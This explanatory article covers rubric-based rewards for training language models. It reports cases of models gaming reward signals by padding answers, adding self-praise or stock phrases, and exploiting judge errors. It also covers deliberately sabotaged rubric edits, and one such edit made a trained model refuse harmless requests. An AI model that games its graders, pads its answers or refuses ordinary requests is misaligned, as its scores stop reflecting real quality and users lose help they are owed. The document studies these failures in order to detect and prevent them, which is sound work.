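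Making the bias smaller delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. In the "feel free" runs, exploitation began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3. The harm to the model's HealthBench score depended on which feature the bonus rewarded. Training without a bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bonus for certain words and to 43.2 with a bonus for a warm closing, and it fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

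A bonus worth half the maximum rubric score is probably much larger than most natural biases, and length was not among the four features. But length has the properties that made a feature easy to find, because the answers in a group nearly always differ in length and longer answers tend to score higher. In the medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, where answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, longer answers met more of the presence criteria, while the share of absence criteria they met had almost no relation to length. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, much of the fall on the physicians' criteria came within the first 50 training steps.

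### Goblins in ChatGPT

A style habit can also spread through a product with hundreds of millions of users before anyone finds its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A later investigation found that the habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

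OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal it had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. The words gained reward because they accompanied playfulness, a quality the designers wanted. OpenAI calls the scoring method only a "reward signal" and doesn't disclose whether it was a written rubric, an AI judge or a preference model, so the case can't show that a criterion was badly worded.

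The company had applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was active, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI says it later trained on some of the rewarded answers, which made the habit more common everywhere. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction bans talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

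A rubric designer can make the same comparison with stored training data. For any feature that a program can detect, such as a closing phrase, a bulleted list or above-median length, the designer compares the average reward of answers to the same question with and without that feature. A consistent gap identifies which answers a person should read, but it doesn't prove bias. Answers that mention goblins, for example, may well earn more because they are more playful.

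### Length penalties

The most direct remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the score. At $c$ per character, the penalty for a sentence of $\ell$ characters is $c\,\ell$, and a program can count the characters without the judge.

Many designs penalise only extreme length. The penalty in *EvoRubric* (2026) is zero up to 4,096 tokens and then grows linearly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers grew longer without a length penalty until training became unstable. Adding the penalty kept their length within a narrow range.

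A penalty that deters padding in responses of ordinary length is harder to set. Suppose each sentence has 100 characters. Under the old burn rubric, the vague sentence about serious burns earned 0.075, so discouraging it would take a penalty above 0.075 per 100 characters. The useful sentence about burns on the face earned 0.24, so it would still raise the score after a penalty slightly above 0.075. But in a rubric with 30 equally weighted criteria, a sentence that fully meets one criterion earns only about 0.03, so the same penalty would discourage even useful sentences.

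A hard limit on how much text is scored can hide excess length. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that was trained to rewrite search queries and learned to add clauses mentioning several things the user might have meant. The scoring system read only the first part of each rewritten query, up to a fixed limit, so text beyond the limit was not penalized. The developers added one factor that lowers the reward as the query exceeds a target length and another that applies when the limit cuts the query off.

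Penalties for being too short have their own risk. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that transcribes documents, explains that such a penalty can give an empty output a higher reward than half a page, because an empty output contains none of the mistakes that other penalties subtract points for. The developers instead multiply the credit for content by a factor that shrinks when the output is much too short, so leaving the output empty doesn't raise the reward. This works for transcription because the correct length is known, which is not true in the same way of an answer about burns.

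Shorter answers also aren't necessarily better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the maximum answer length and trained the model again. The answers were 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria barely changed, at 27.1 compared with 26.0. The model still earned easy points instead of addressing the main decision.

### Length-adjusted comparison

A second remedy leaves training alone and corrects the scores used to compare models. The adjusted score for HealthBench Professional, a benchmark based on clinicians' conversations with AI models, is

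$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

where $s$ is the rubric score from 0 to 1 and $\ell$ the answer's length in characters. With $c = 2.94 \times 10^{-5}$, each extra thousand characters costs 2.9 points out of 100. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and a shorter one gains.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies it to HealthBench Hard with a larger $c$, which lowers the score by 7.8 points for each additional thousand characters. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700. Undoing the adjustment for those lengths gives scores of roughly 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6-sol. With the adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25.3 and GPT-5.6-sol 41.2.

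The result depends heavily on $c$. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated it at 5.8 points per thousand characters by collecting answers at several levels of verbosity and measuring how fast scores rose with length. The neutral length is the median for the models tested, which was 1,151 characters on one of the two kinds of task. An answer with a safety-critical error stays at zero however short it is.

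This method treats any score increase from extra length as undeserved, but some of it is deserved, as with essays. For example, a model asked for a longer answer may add a warning sign that the patient needs to know about. The fitted slope includes the points gained from that addition, so the adjustment removes them.

Developers who aim for the adjusted score can also cut too much. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system built for HealthBench Professional. Among 525 of its answers, those under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score (0.47) because they left out items the rubrics required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The developers then told the system what to cut, such as preambles and transitional filler, and what never to drop, such as doses and warning signs. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters,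 and the score improved.

### Conciseness criteria

A criterion against padding can distinguish useful length from useless length, which a character count can't. But it works only if the judge notices the padding, and "padding" is hard to define. When Chen, Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad scientific claims without changing their meaning, most annotators judged that 67% of the first batch had changed in meaning. Even filler such as "as is well known" adds a claim. A criterion is easier to apply if it names the kinds of material to leave out, as the instructions in *MDIA* do.

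The penalty also has to be large enough to deter padding. A yes-or-no criterion deducts its points only once, so an answer that loses the 1 point for unhelpful material under the new burn rubric can add more without losing further points on that criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a stronger penalty. It sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Adding a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points under this method but did not lower it under the weighted sum.

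Models trained this way scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for models trained on the weighted sum and 54.1 before training. The failure clauses contributed little to the gain over the weighted sum. Without them the score was 34.5, a difference within the variation between runs. Training with a judge that read the same criteria and gave one overall score worked equally well, at 36.7. With the grouped criteria, answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's, because an answer could earn points for each group separately.

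### Style-matched test pairs

Before choosing a remedy, a designer needs to know whether the extra length comes from the judge or from the rubric. Test pairs that separate content from style can show this. For the burn rubric, a writer could prepare a correct and an incorrect answer, each in a short and a long version, and have the judge score all four. If the long correct answer scores higher than the short one although both meet the same criteria, the judge favours length. The incorrect answer also has to appear in both lengths, because a set in which the right answer is always shorter would reward the opposite bias, as RewardBench does.

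Someone who knows the subject should check the long versions, because padding easily adds claims. The same design works for other features, such as bullet points, a confident tone or a friendly closing. The test only detects bias. If it finds any, the designer can try another judge or add a decision rule, then test again. If the judge passes and the answers still grow during training, the rubric is rewarding the additions, and the designer should look at which criteria the added sentences meet.

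A reasonable approach for answers about burns combines a criterion that names the unwanted material, a length penalty that starts well above what any good answer needs, and a clinician's review of the longest high-scoring answers. If those answers contain advice a reader would want, the penalty starts at too short a length.

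## Choosing who writes the rubric and who grades

The burn rubric has needed a clinician at almost every step, to weigh running water against the two warnings, list the signs that a burn needs medical care, and read the longest answers. No clinician will do this for thousands of training questions, so most developers have a language model write the rubrics and the same model or another one grade the answers.

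Writing a rubric and grading with it can fail separately, since a rubric can have gaps and a grader can credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet. People or models can do either job. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, and AI judges apply them. In the self-rewarded training of Yuan and colleagues, the researchers wrote one prompt, and the model being trained used it to grade itself. Some judges do both jobs. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write their own criteria before giving a verdict, so nobody can inspect a fixed rubric beforehand.

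### Stretching a small amount of expert time

When Gunjal and colleagues trained models with rubrics, those that a model wrote from a reference answer worked about as well as those that physicians wrote, and better than those that a model wrote without a reference answer. They want rubrics grounded in human experts or their "high-quality proxies". A reference answer is such a proxy, because whoever wrote it has already decided most of what a good answer should contain.

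*RubricRAG* (2026) instead helps the model by looking up rubrics that experts wrote for other questions. It also reports that human-written rubrics for the specific question separate good answers from bad ones better than coarser rubrics do. The bad answers in that test came from a model following randomly chosen rubrics, so they were probably easier to spot than the flawed answers of a model in training.

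Experts can also correct a rubric drafted by a model. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) used o3 and Claude Opus 4 to read the records of programming agents, a job that would have taken people weeks, and to propose behaviours that distinguished successful attempts from failures. Experts then merged overlapping items, split broad ones and tightened the definitions until the list settled at 24 behaviours.

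*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained why some found better documents than others, and the team turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria. Before training, they checked that the judge's scores ranked rewrites as the experts had. The check used the same set of rewrites, with only the experts' outcome labels held back, so it didn't test how the rubric would handle rewrites of a new kind. A designer who copies the method should set some graded examples aside completely.

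### Whether a generated rubric can be worse than none

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* reports that GPT-4o picked the better of two answers less often when it used a rubric it had written from the question alone than when it used no rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly. Each judge wrote its own rubrics. JudgeBench contains difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and PPE contains people's votes on chatbot answers.

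| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing eight sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Split, filtered and reweighted | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

A score of 42.9% is suspicious because a rubric that merely failed to help should score about 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Under the scoring rule, an answer wins only if its total is strictly higher, and two answers to the same question will often meet the same broad criteria. If ties counted as errors, a tie in one pair out of seven would be enough to explain the shortfall.

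A later test supports this reading. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ties half credit in *Rubric Armor*, rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the question alone scored 61.5% on JudgeBench. The comparison is loose because they used a different judge and didn't test it without a rubric. The no-rubric judge in the table also had a different task, comparing two answers directly instead of adding up separate verdicts.

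The result therefore suggests that rubrics written from the question alone often fail to separate answers, but it doesn't show that generated criteria favor the wrong ones. Failing to separate answers is still a problem for training, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers with tied scores. Sample answers helped GPT-4o a great deal on JudgeBench, but in the other three columns the judge still did slightly better without any rubric.

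### Splitting and filtering the criteria

In the method behind the table's last row, a model reads the question and eight sample answers and drafts a rubric. It then splits every criterion that more than two of the eight answers meet. If six answers pass "says when to see a doctor", for example, the model looks for narrower criteria that tell those six apart. One filter removes near-duplicates, and another removes any criterion that favours the answers of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over GPT-4o's. The cycle ends after 15 rejected proposals. By then, the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

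A formula shows what the extra criteria can achieve. Suppose each of $m$ equally weighted criteria leans towards the better answer by $\mu$ on average, with noise of size $\sigma$, and the noise on any two criteria has correlation $\rho$. The chance that the total picks the wrong answer is then at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The last fraction is the effective number of criteria from the discussion of halo. With a correlation of 0.5, going from 7 criteria to 20 raises the effective number only from 1.75 to 1.90. With a correlation of 0.1, it rises from 4.4 to 6.9. So splitting criteria is worthwhile only if the new ones measure something new. The method also gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to agree. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 3.3 points higher with that weighting than with equal weights.

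The formula assumes that every criterion tends to favor the better answer. The filter is meant to ensure this by removing criteria that favor a weaker model's answer. But *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* warns that people may prefer the weaker model's answer where caution, brevity or a refusal matters, and recommends turning the filter off in those domains. For example, the filter could remove a criterion that penalizes padding because the weaker model writes less.

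The source of the sample answers also mattered. GPT-4o's rubrics scored 73.3% with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.4% with Gemini's alone and 62.3% with GPT-4o's alone. A rubric that a model writes from only its own answers probably tends to omit whatever those answers all lack.

In training, the method raised Qwen3-4B's score on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, from 77.9 to 82.8. Rubrics written from sample answers without any splitting or filtering raised that score to 79.2 but lowered the model's safety score from 75.9 to 71.1. They also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's safety score from 70.1 to 61.0. These results suggest that designers should check more than the average score when testing generated rubrics.

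### Several writers and harder criteria

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, generated about 110,000 rubrics, including those Mahmoud and colleagues used to train the medical model described earlier. Li and colleagues argue that a rubric written from a question alone tends to include generic or invented requirements. They measured the effect of each fix for this problem by training Qwen3-14B-Base on the resulting medical rubrics.

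| Rubric writing, with each step added to the previous ones | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, from the question | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| A reference answer and a list of principles for good rubrics | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Several models' rubrics merged into one | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Harder criteria, based on what sets two excellent answers apart | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Li and colleagues merged several models' rubrics because a single writer has blind spots and may penalise a good answer for being organised differently. They added the harder criteria because strong models had begun to satisfy the basic ones, which therefore no longer gave those models anything to learn from.

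They also used only positive weights. Adding penalties for common faults lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. This choice may have contributed to the shortage of absence criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues found in the collection. HealthBench was very unlikely to reveal this shortage because its own rubrics also put most of their weight on presence criteria.

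### Questions that have no honest answer

Generated rubrics are particularly unreliable when the right response is that the evidence doesn't settle the question. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 such tasks, each with a packet of documents and a question worded to elicit a firm conclusion. One task is to give a single probability, to one decimal place, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the packet reports no prevention trials and gives no such probability.

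A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric for this task that gave 15 points for stating a percentage, 15 for not hedging and 20 for the figure 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials had taken place. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents don't support any figure scored 36.

Eleven models were given a neutral prompt and wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote the answer it expected to score highest, and a smaller Claude model graded that answer and an honest one. Opus then checked its own answer against a certificate, a list of claims the documents do and don't support. Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if Opus's answer violated the certificate and still scored at least as high as the honest one. Opus 5's rubrics were exploited on 8% of tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini's on 26%.

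On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the exploitation rates ranged from 36% to 98%, while rubrics written to follow the certificates were never exploited. That result is less impressive because the certificates supplied both the rubrics and the definition of a violation, but it does show that the judge could apply a sound rubric to these tasks.

The exploitation rate depends heavily on which model does the checking. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics and attacking answers and changed only the checker. The rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. Opus 5 had also written the rubrics, so it may be less likely to notice faults that come from its own reading of the task, but a test with one rubric writer can't establish that. Chance also affects the result. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, 27 tasks had both rubrics that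 were exploited and rubrics that weren't.

Asking the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the rate from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Opus 5. A specific criterion would probably reduce it more. For example, if someone asks exactly how many days a burn will take to heal but doesn't describe the burn, the rubric could penalise an answer that "gives a precise healing time that the question does not support".

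### Attacking the rubric before training does

Yang and colleagues use this kind of attack to repair rubrics. One model tries to write a bad answer that passes every criterion, and a judge confirms that it gets full marks. A second judge confirms, without relying on the rubric, that the defect is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The loop runs for at most seven rounds. In their simplest example, the original rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks.

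When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics, accuracy averaged over nine sets of paired answers rose from 70.1% with rubrics written directly from the question to 77.1% with repaired ones. The best competing method reached 74.0%. On JudgeBench, the average number of criteria barely changed (from 4.4 to 4.7), so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

The attacking model has to write out the bad answer in full. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, hardly better than with no repair. When it wrote answers that passed the rubric but had no deliberate fault, accuracy was 72.8%. Likewise, for a person reviewing a rubric, writing a bad answer like the one that recommends butter for a burn is more useful than rereading the criteria and trying to imagine what is missing.

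Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on the rubrics. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that adjusted for length or style, though some margins were below one point. The method requires several model calls for every question, and a mistaken quality judge can add a criterion that penalises good answers.

Another approach is to train the rubric writer. Rubric-ARM, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), alternates between training a model that writes rubrics and a judge that uses them, both to match people's preferences. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, its rubrics averaged 68.5%, below those Gemini wrote with no special method. They did well on difficult chat questions (78.3% against Gemini's 74.7%) but badly on mathematics and safety. The comparison may be unfair to joint training, because GPT-4.1-mini applied every method's rubrics,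 in place of the judge trained with Rubric-ARM's writer. But a designer who plans to change judges later should expect the same disadvantage.

### The strength of the grader

The choice of grader affects the trained model even when the rubrics stay the same. Li and colleagues trained the same model on the same medical rubrics with each of four graders. The trained models' HealthBench scores were 60.3 with Qwen2.5-7B as the grader, 62.3 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, 66.2 with GPT-OSS-120B and 66.4 with Qwen3-235B. They chose GPT-OSS-120B because Qwen3-235B was several times slower.

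Choosing a grader by its agreement with people would have favored a smaller, cheaper model. On 940 criteria, agreement (kappa) was 0.58 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.74 for the 30-billion one and no higher than 0.80 for the largest. The 30-billion model came close to the largest, yet the model trained with it as grader scored about four points lower. Training probably exploits grading errors that are rare in an ordinary sample of answers.

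### A model that grades itself

In self-rewarded training, the grader is no stronger than the model it trains. Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, chosen so that the scores matched people's rankings. In two further rounds, the model judged its own answers with the five-point prompt and learned from the resulting pairs (see the first section).

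The first round produced 3,964 usable pairs with the judging examples but only 541 without them. Without the examples, the model gave nearly every answer a 4, so most answers tied.

Yuan and colleagues also compared their prompt, which adds a point for each condition met, with one that describes five levels and asks the judge to choose one. They tested both on the model before it had seen any judging examples. Its ordering of answer pairs matched people's 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt and 26.6% with the other. They suggest that the additive form breaks the judgment into smaller questions. Ties can't fully explain the low figure, because the second prompt's scores also correlated negatively with people's rankings (−0.18). But the prompts also differ in content. The second reserves its middle level for helpful answers that don't sound like an AI assistant, a distinction that a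 lightly trained model could easily misapply. The comparison also used only one old model and one test set, so it is weak evidence for preferring additive scales in general.

| | After human data | After self-grading, round 1 | After self-grading, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered as people ordered them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
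| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became a better judge while training on its own scores, but only by three points, after the human-ranked examples had added nearly 14. GPT-4 rated the later answers clearly better, and the researchers also favoured them in blind comparisons on 50 requests. But the answers had more than doubled in length, and AI judges of that period tended to reward length. Yuan and colleagues say that length may be a factor and leave open whether reward hacking occurred. The model gained little in mathematics and reasoning, where recognising a correct answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one.

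### What later self-grading changed

Later researchers mostly tried to make the grading more trustworthy. In one extension, the model also judges its own judgments. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution, because judging whole answers had worked poorly in mathematics. A model's written verdicts can also conflict with the preferences implied by its own probabilities, and *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains the two to agree. This removes noise, but the two can still agree on a wrong verdict.

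The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes self-grading in a large commercial model. The model compares its own answers using a core rubric on qualities such as clarity and objectivity, rules against reward hacking, and rubrics that people wrote for particular kinds of task. Two of the rules ban phrases that please a judge, namely opening praise for the user or the question and explanations of why the answer is good. Moonshot also keeps training the grader on tasks with checkable results, to ground its grading of other tasks in external evidence.

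According to the report, the rules against judge-pleasing language have a side effect. They also discourage disclaimers and hedging, so the grader may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, tested whether other judges also see the gains from self-grading. They trained a model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. The grader used rubrics that were drawn from published papers and hidden from the model in training. Human experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of machine-learning research goals, and a jury of stronger models found relative improvements of 12 to 22%. The model could learn from a copy of itself because the rubrics, unlike the five-point prompt of Yuan and colleagues, gave the grader knowledge that the writer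 of the plan lacked.

Self-preference remains a concern. The research group Epoch AI (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. In self-rewarded training, every candidate answer comes from the same model, so a fixed bonus for its own writing would raise every score equally and cancel out. The bias can still do harm if the model favours whichever answer is most typical of its style. The harm is more obvious when the model compares its answers with a person's or decides whether a new version is good enough to release.

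### Edits that pass the usual check

People usually revise a rubric after writing it. Someone rewords a vague criterion, reruns the judge on a benchmark of human-labelled pairs, and keeps the edit if agreement with the human labels hasn't dropped. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an edit can pass this check and still change the judge's preferences on other kinds of request.

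They deliberately searched for harmful rubric edits. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the worst edits roughly maintained or raised agreement on the benchmark but lowered it elsewhere by 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness. When they refined rubrics with only the benchmark in mind, the changes elsewhere were smaller, ranging from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 2.4. Ordinary editing is thus much less dangerous than sabotage, but its effects outside the benchmark are still unpredictable.

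The shift carried over to models trained on the judge's labels. Ding and colleagues trained one model on labels from the original rubric and another on labels from the edited one. On the affected kinds of request, the model trained on the edited rubric's labels won only 40 to 42% of comparisons. It also lost more often than it won on requests from the benchmark's own domain, where the judge had passed its check. In one example, an edited rubric described not engaging as the safest course, and the trained model began refusing harmless requests.

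The usual safeguards helped only partly. Showing the judge correctly labelled examples made little difference. A majority vote among three judges cut the 9.5-point loss to 5.8, and requiring the edit to pass a second benchmark cut it to 4.3. But the second benchmark did not reduce the 27.9-point loss. Reading the rubrics didn't help either, because both human and AI reviewers tended to prefer the edited versions to the originals.

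### Who should review a change

Whether a person or a model proposes an edit to the rubric, the reviewer who approves it should know the subject and have had no part in the edit. The reviewer should read pairs of answers whose ranking the edit reverses, not just the new wording. These pairs should come from real questions the editor hasn't seen, in every area where the rubric will apply, including areas the edit wasn't about.

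Suppose an engineer changes the burn rubric's penalty from "includes material that does not help someone treat a mild burn" to "includes anything other than the steps for treating the burn". The new version is shorter and easier to check. For questions that ask only what to do, it may hardly change how the answers rank. But when a parent asks about a toddler's burn, an answer that explains why burns are riskier in small children loses a point, and an answer without that explanation may rank above it. A clinician who saw only the new wording might approve it, but would be much less likely to approve that change in ranking.

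One edit to the prompt that generates rubrics can change thousands of them at once, too many for anyone to read. But a clinician can read a sample of the pairs of responses whose ranking reversed, drawn separately from each kind of question so that it includes the rare and dangerous kinds as well as the common ones.

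## Checking and changing the rubric during training

A clinician who approves the burn rubric before training can test it only on the answers the model writes at that point. A few hundred steps later the model writes differently, because training has moved it toward whatever the judge rewards. The designer has to keep checking the rubric against new answers and may have to change it.

In large essay-marking programmes, examiners get tired, or grow harsher or more lenient over several days, so supervisors slip essays with agreed scores into each examiner's pile and retrain anyone whose marks drift. The same check would miss reward hacking, because an AI judge with fixed settings gives an old answer about the same score at the end of training as at the start. The designer has to test the judge on new answers from the current model.

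### A monitoring procedure

1. Before training, set aside several hundred questions that the model will never train on. Keep half for the final evaluation, and use the other half to decide when to stop or change something.
2. Every 20 to 25 training steps, have the current model answer the questions. Have the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family score the same answers with the same full rubric.
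3. Every few checks, show the stronger judge the current model's answers beside the original model's, in both orders and without the rubric, and ask which is better.
4. Ask someone who knows the subject to read some of the answers on which these judgments conflict.
5. Save a copy of the model at every check, so that training can resume from a point before the trouble began.

The stronger judge is affordable because it scores few answers. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the model wrote roughly 53,000 training answers between checks, but only 300 test answers. Even if the stronger judge cost 20 times as much per answer, scoring those 300 would add only about 11% to the cost of judging.

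| Training judge's score | Stronger judge's score | Preferred without a rubric | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Current model | Real improvement | Continue |
| Rises | Stalls or falls | Either | The judge credits criteria that the answers don't meet | Go back to an earlier copy; use a stronger judge or clearer criteria |
| Rises | Rises | Original model | The rubric omits something | Add criteria |
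| Stalls | Stalls | Either | The criteria no longer separate the answers, or the model has reached its limit | Add harder criteria, or stop |

### Why the curves have to diverge

A fixed difference in strictness between two judges lowers the stricter judge's whole curve by the same amount, so it cannot make one curve rise while the other falls.

*Rubric Dropout* reports this kind of divergence in Qwen3-8B, trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the model's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the score from Claude peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then declined while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%, widening the gap from 29 points to 44. In a second run, on science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

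Diverging curves don't prove that the answers are getting worse. If the stronger judge penalizes long answers and the answers keep getting longer, its score can fall even though the content is no worse. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't rule out that this judge's errors change as the answers change, so they looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every answer ran up to the length limit. This makes a real decline much more likely than a quirk in Claude's scoring.

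### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the comparison with two training judges, the weak GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. With the weak judge, the training score in both medicine and science rose until the end of training or close to it, while the reference score stalled. The table shows the medical runs in percentages. The reference score counts a criterion only if all three models on the reference panel mark it as met. HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 scores with physicians' rubrics, is an outside check.

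| Training step | Weak judge: reference score | Weak judge: HealthBench | Strong judge: HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 36.9 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 400 | 36.5 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Training with the weak judge helped for the first 200 steps. After that, the model lost about a fifth of its HealthBench gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving until about step 350. The loss was only 1.5 points in a single run, but it happened while the training score was still rising.

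To see what the model was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. For criterion $k$ at check $t$, let $N_{k,t}$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and let $J_{k,t}$ be 1 if all three reference judges reject it. With $w_k$ as the weight, and summing over all test questions,

$$\text{exploitation rate}_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_{k,t}\, J_{k,t}}{\sum_k w_k\, N_{k,t}}$$

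Suppose the judge newly credits an answer about burns for mentioning water (weight 3), when to see a doctor (2) and ice (2), but every panel member finds that the answer never says when to see a doctor. The rate for that answer is 2 of the 7 newly credited points, or 29%. The measure is cautious because a criterion counts toward the rate only if every panel member rejects it.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

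A rate of 65% covers only credits gained since the last check, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the score is false. The rate also tends to rise once a model has met most of the criteria it can genuinely meet, because few genuine gains are left. Inconsistent judgments on borderline criteria can raise it too. But when the rate is high, further training is mostly reinforcing the judge's mistakes.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted such a large difference. When both judges were compared with medical and science experts, GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points below GPT-OSS-120B on a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight (76.3 against 80.2 in medicine, 74.5 against 80.1 in science). The answers in that test came from GPT-4 models that had not been trained to score well with either judge.

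Comparing the two judges' scores would have revealed the problem with GPT-4o-mini but not the omissions in the rubric, which also affected the strong judge's runs. Overall quality, rated without the rubric on a seven-point scale, fell by about 2.3 points in medicine with the weak judge and about 1 with the strong one. In science it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3, respectively. The procedure therefore includes a comparison without the rubric even when the two scored curves agree.

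### A check that uses the model's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no second judge. The model in training normally sees only the question. For this check, the researchers put the rubric in its instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test questions. They then compute how probable the model finds each of those answers with the rubric in view and without it. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

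$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

The gap is normally negative because the answers come from the model that can see the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, what the model writes without seeing the rubric becomes more like what it would write if it could see it.

The rubric-guided answers make a good target. Even before training, the model met about 75% of the medical rubrics' weight when it could read them, about twice its best score without them. The score with the rubrics stayed high throughout training, so any narrowing of the gap between the two scores was not due to the target getting worse.

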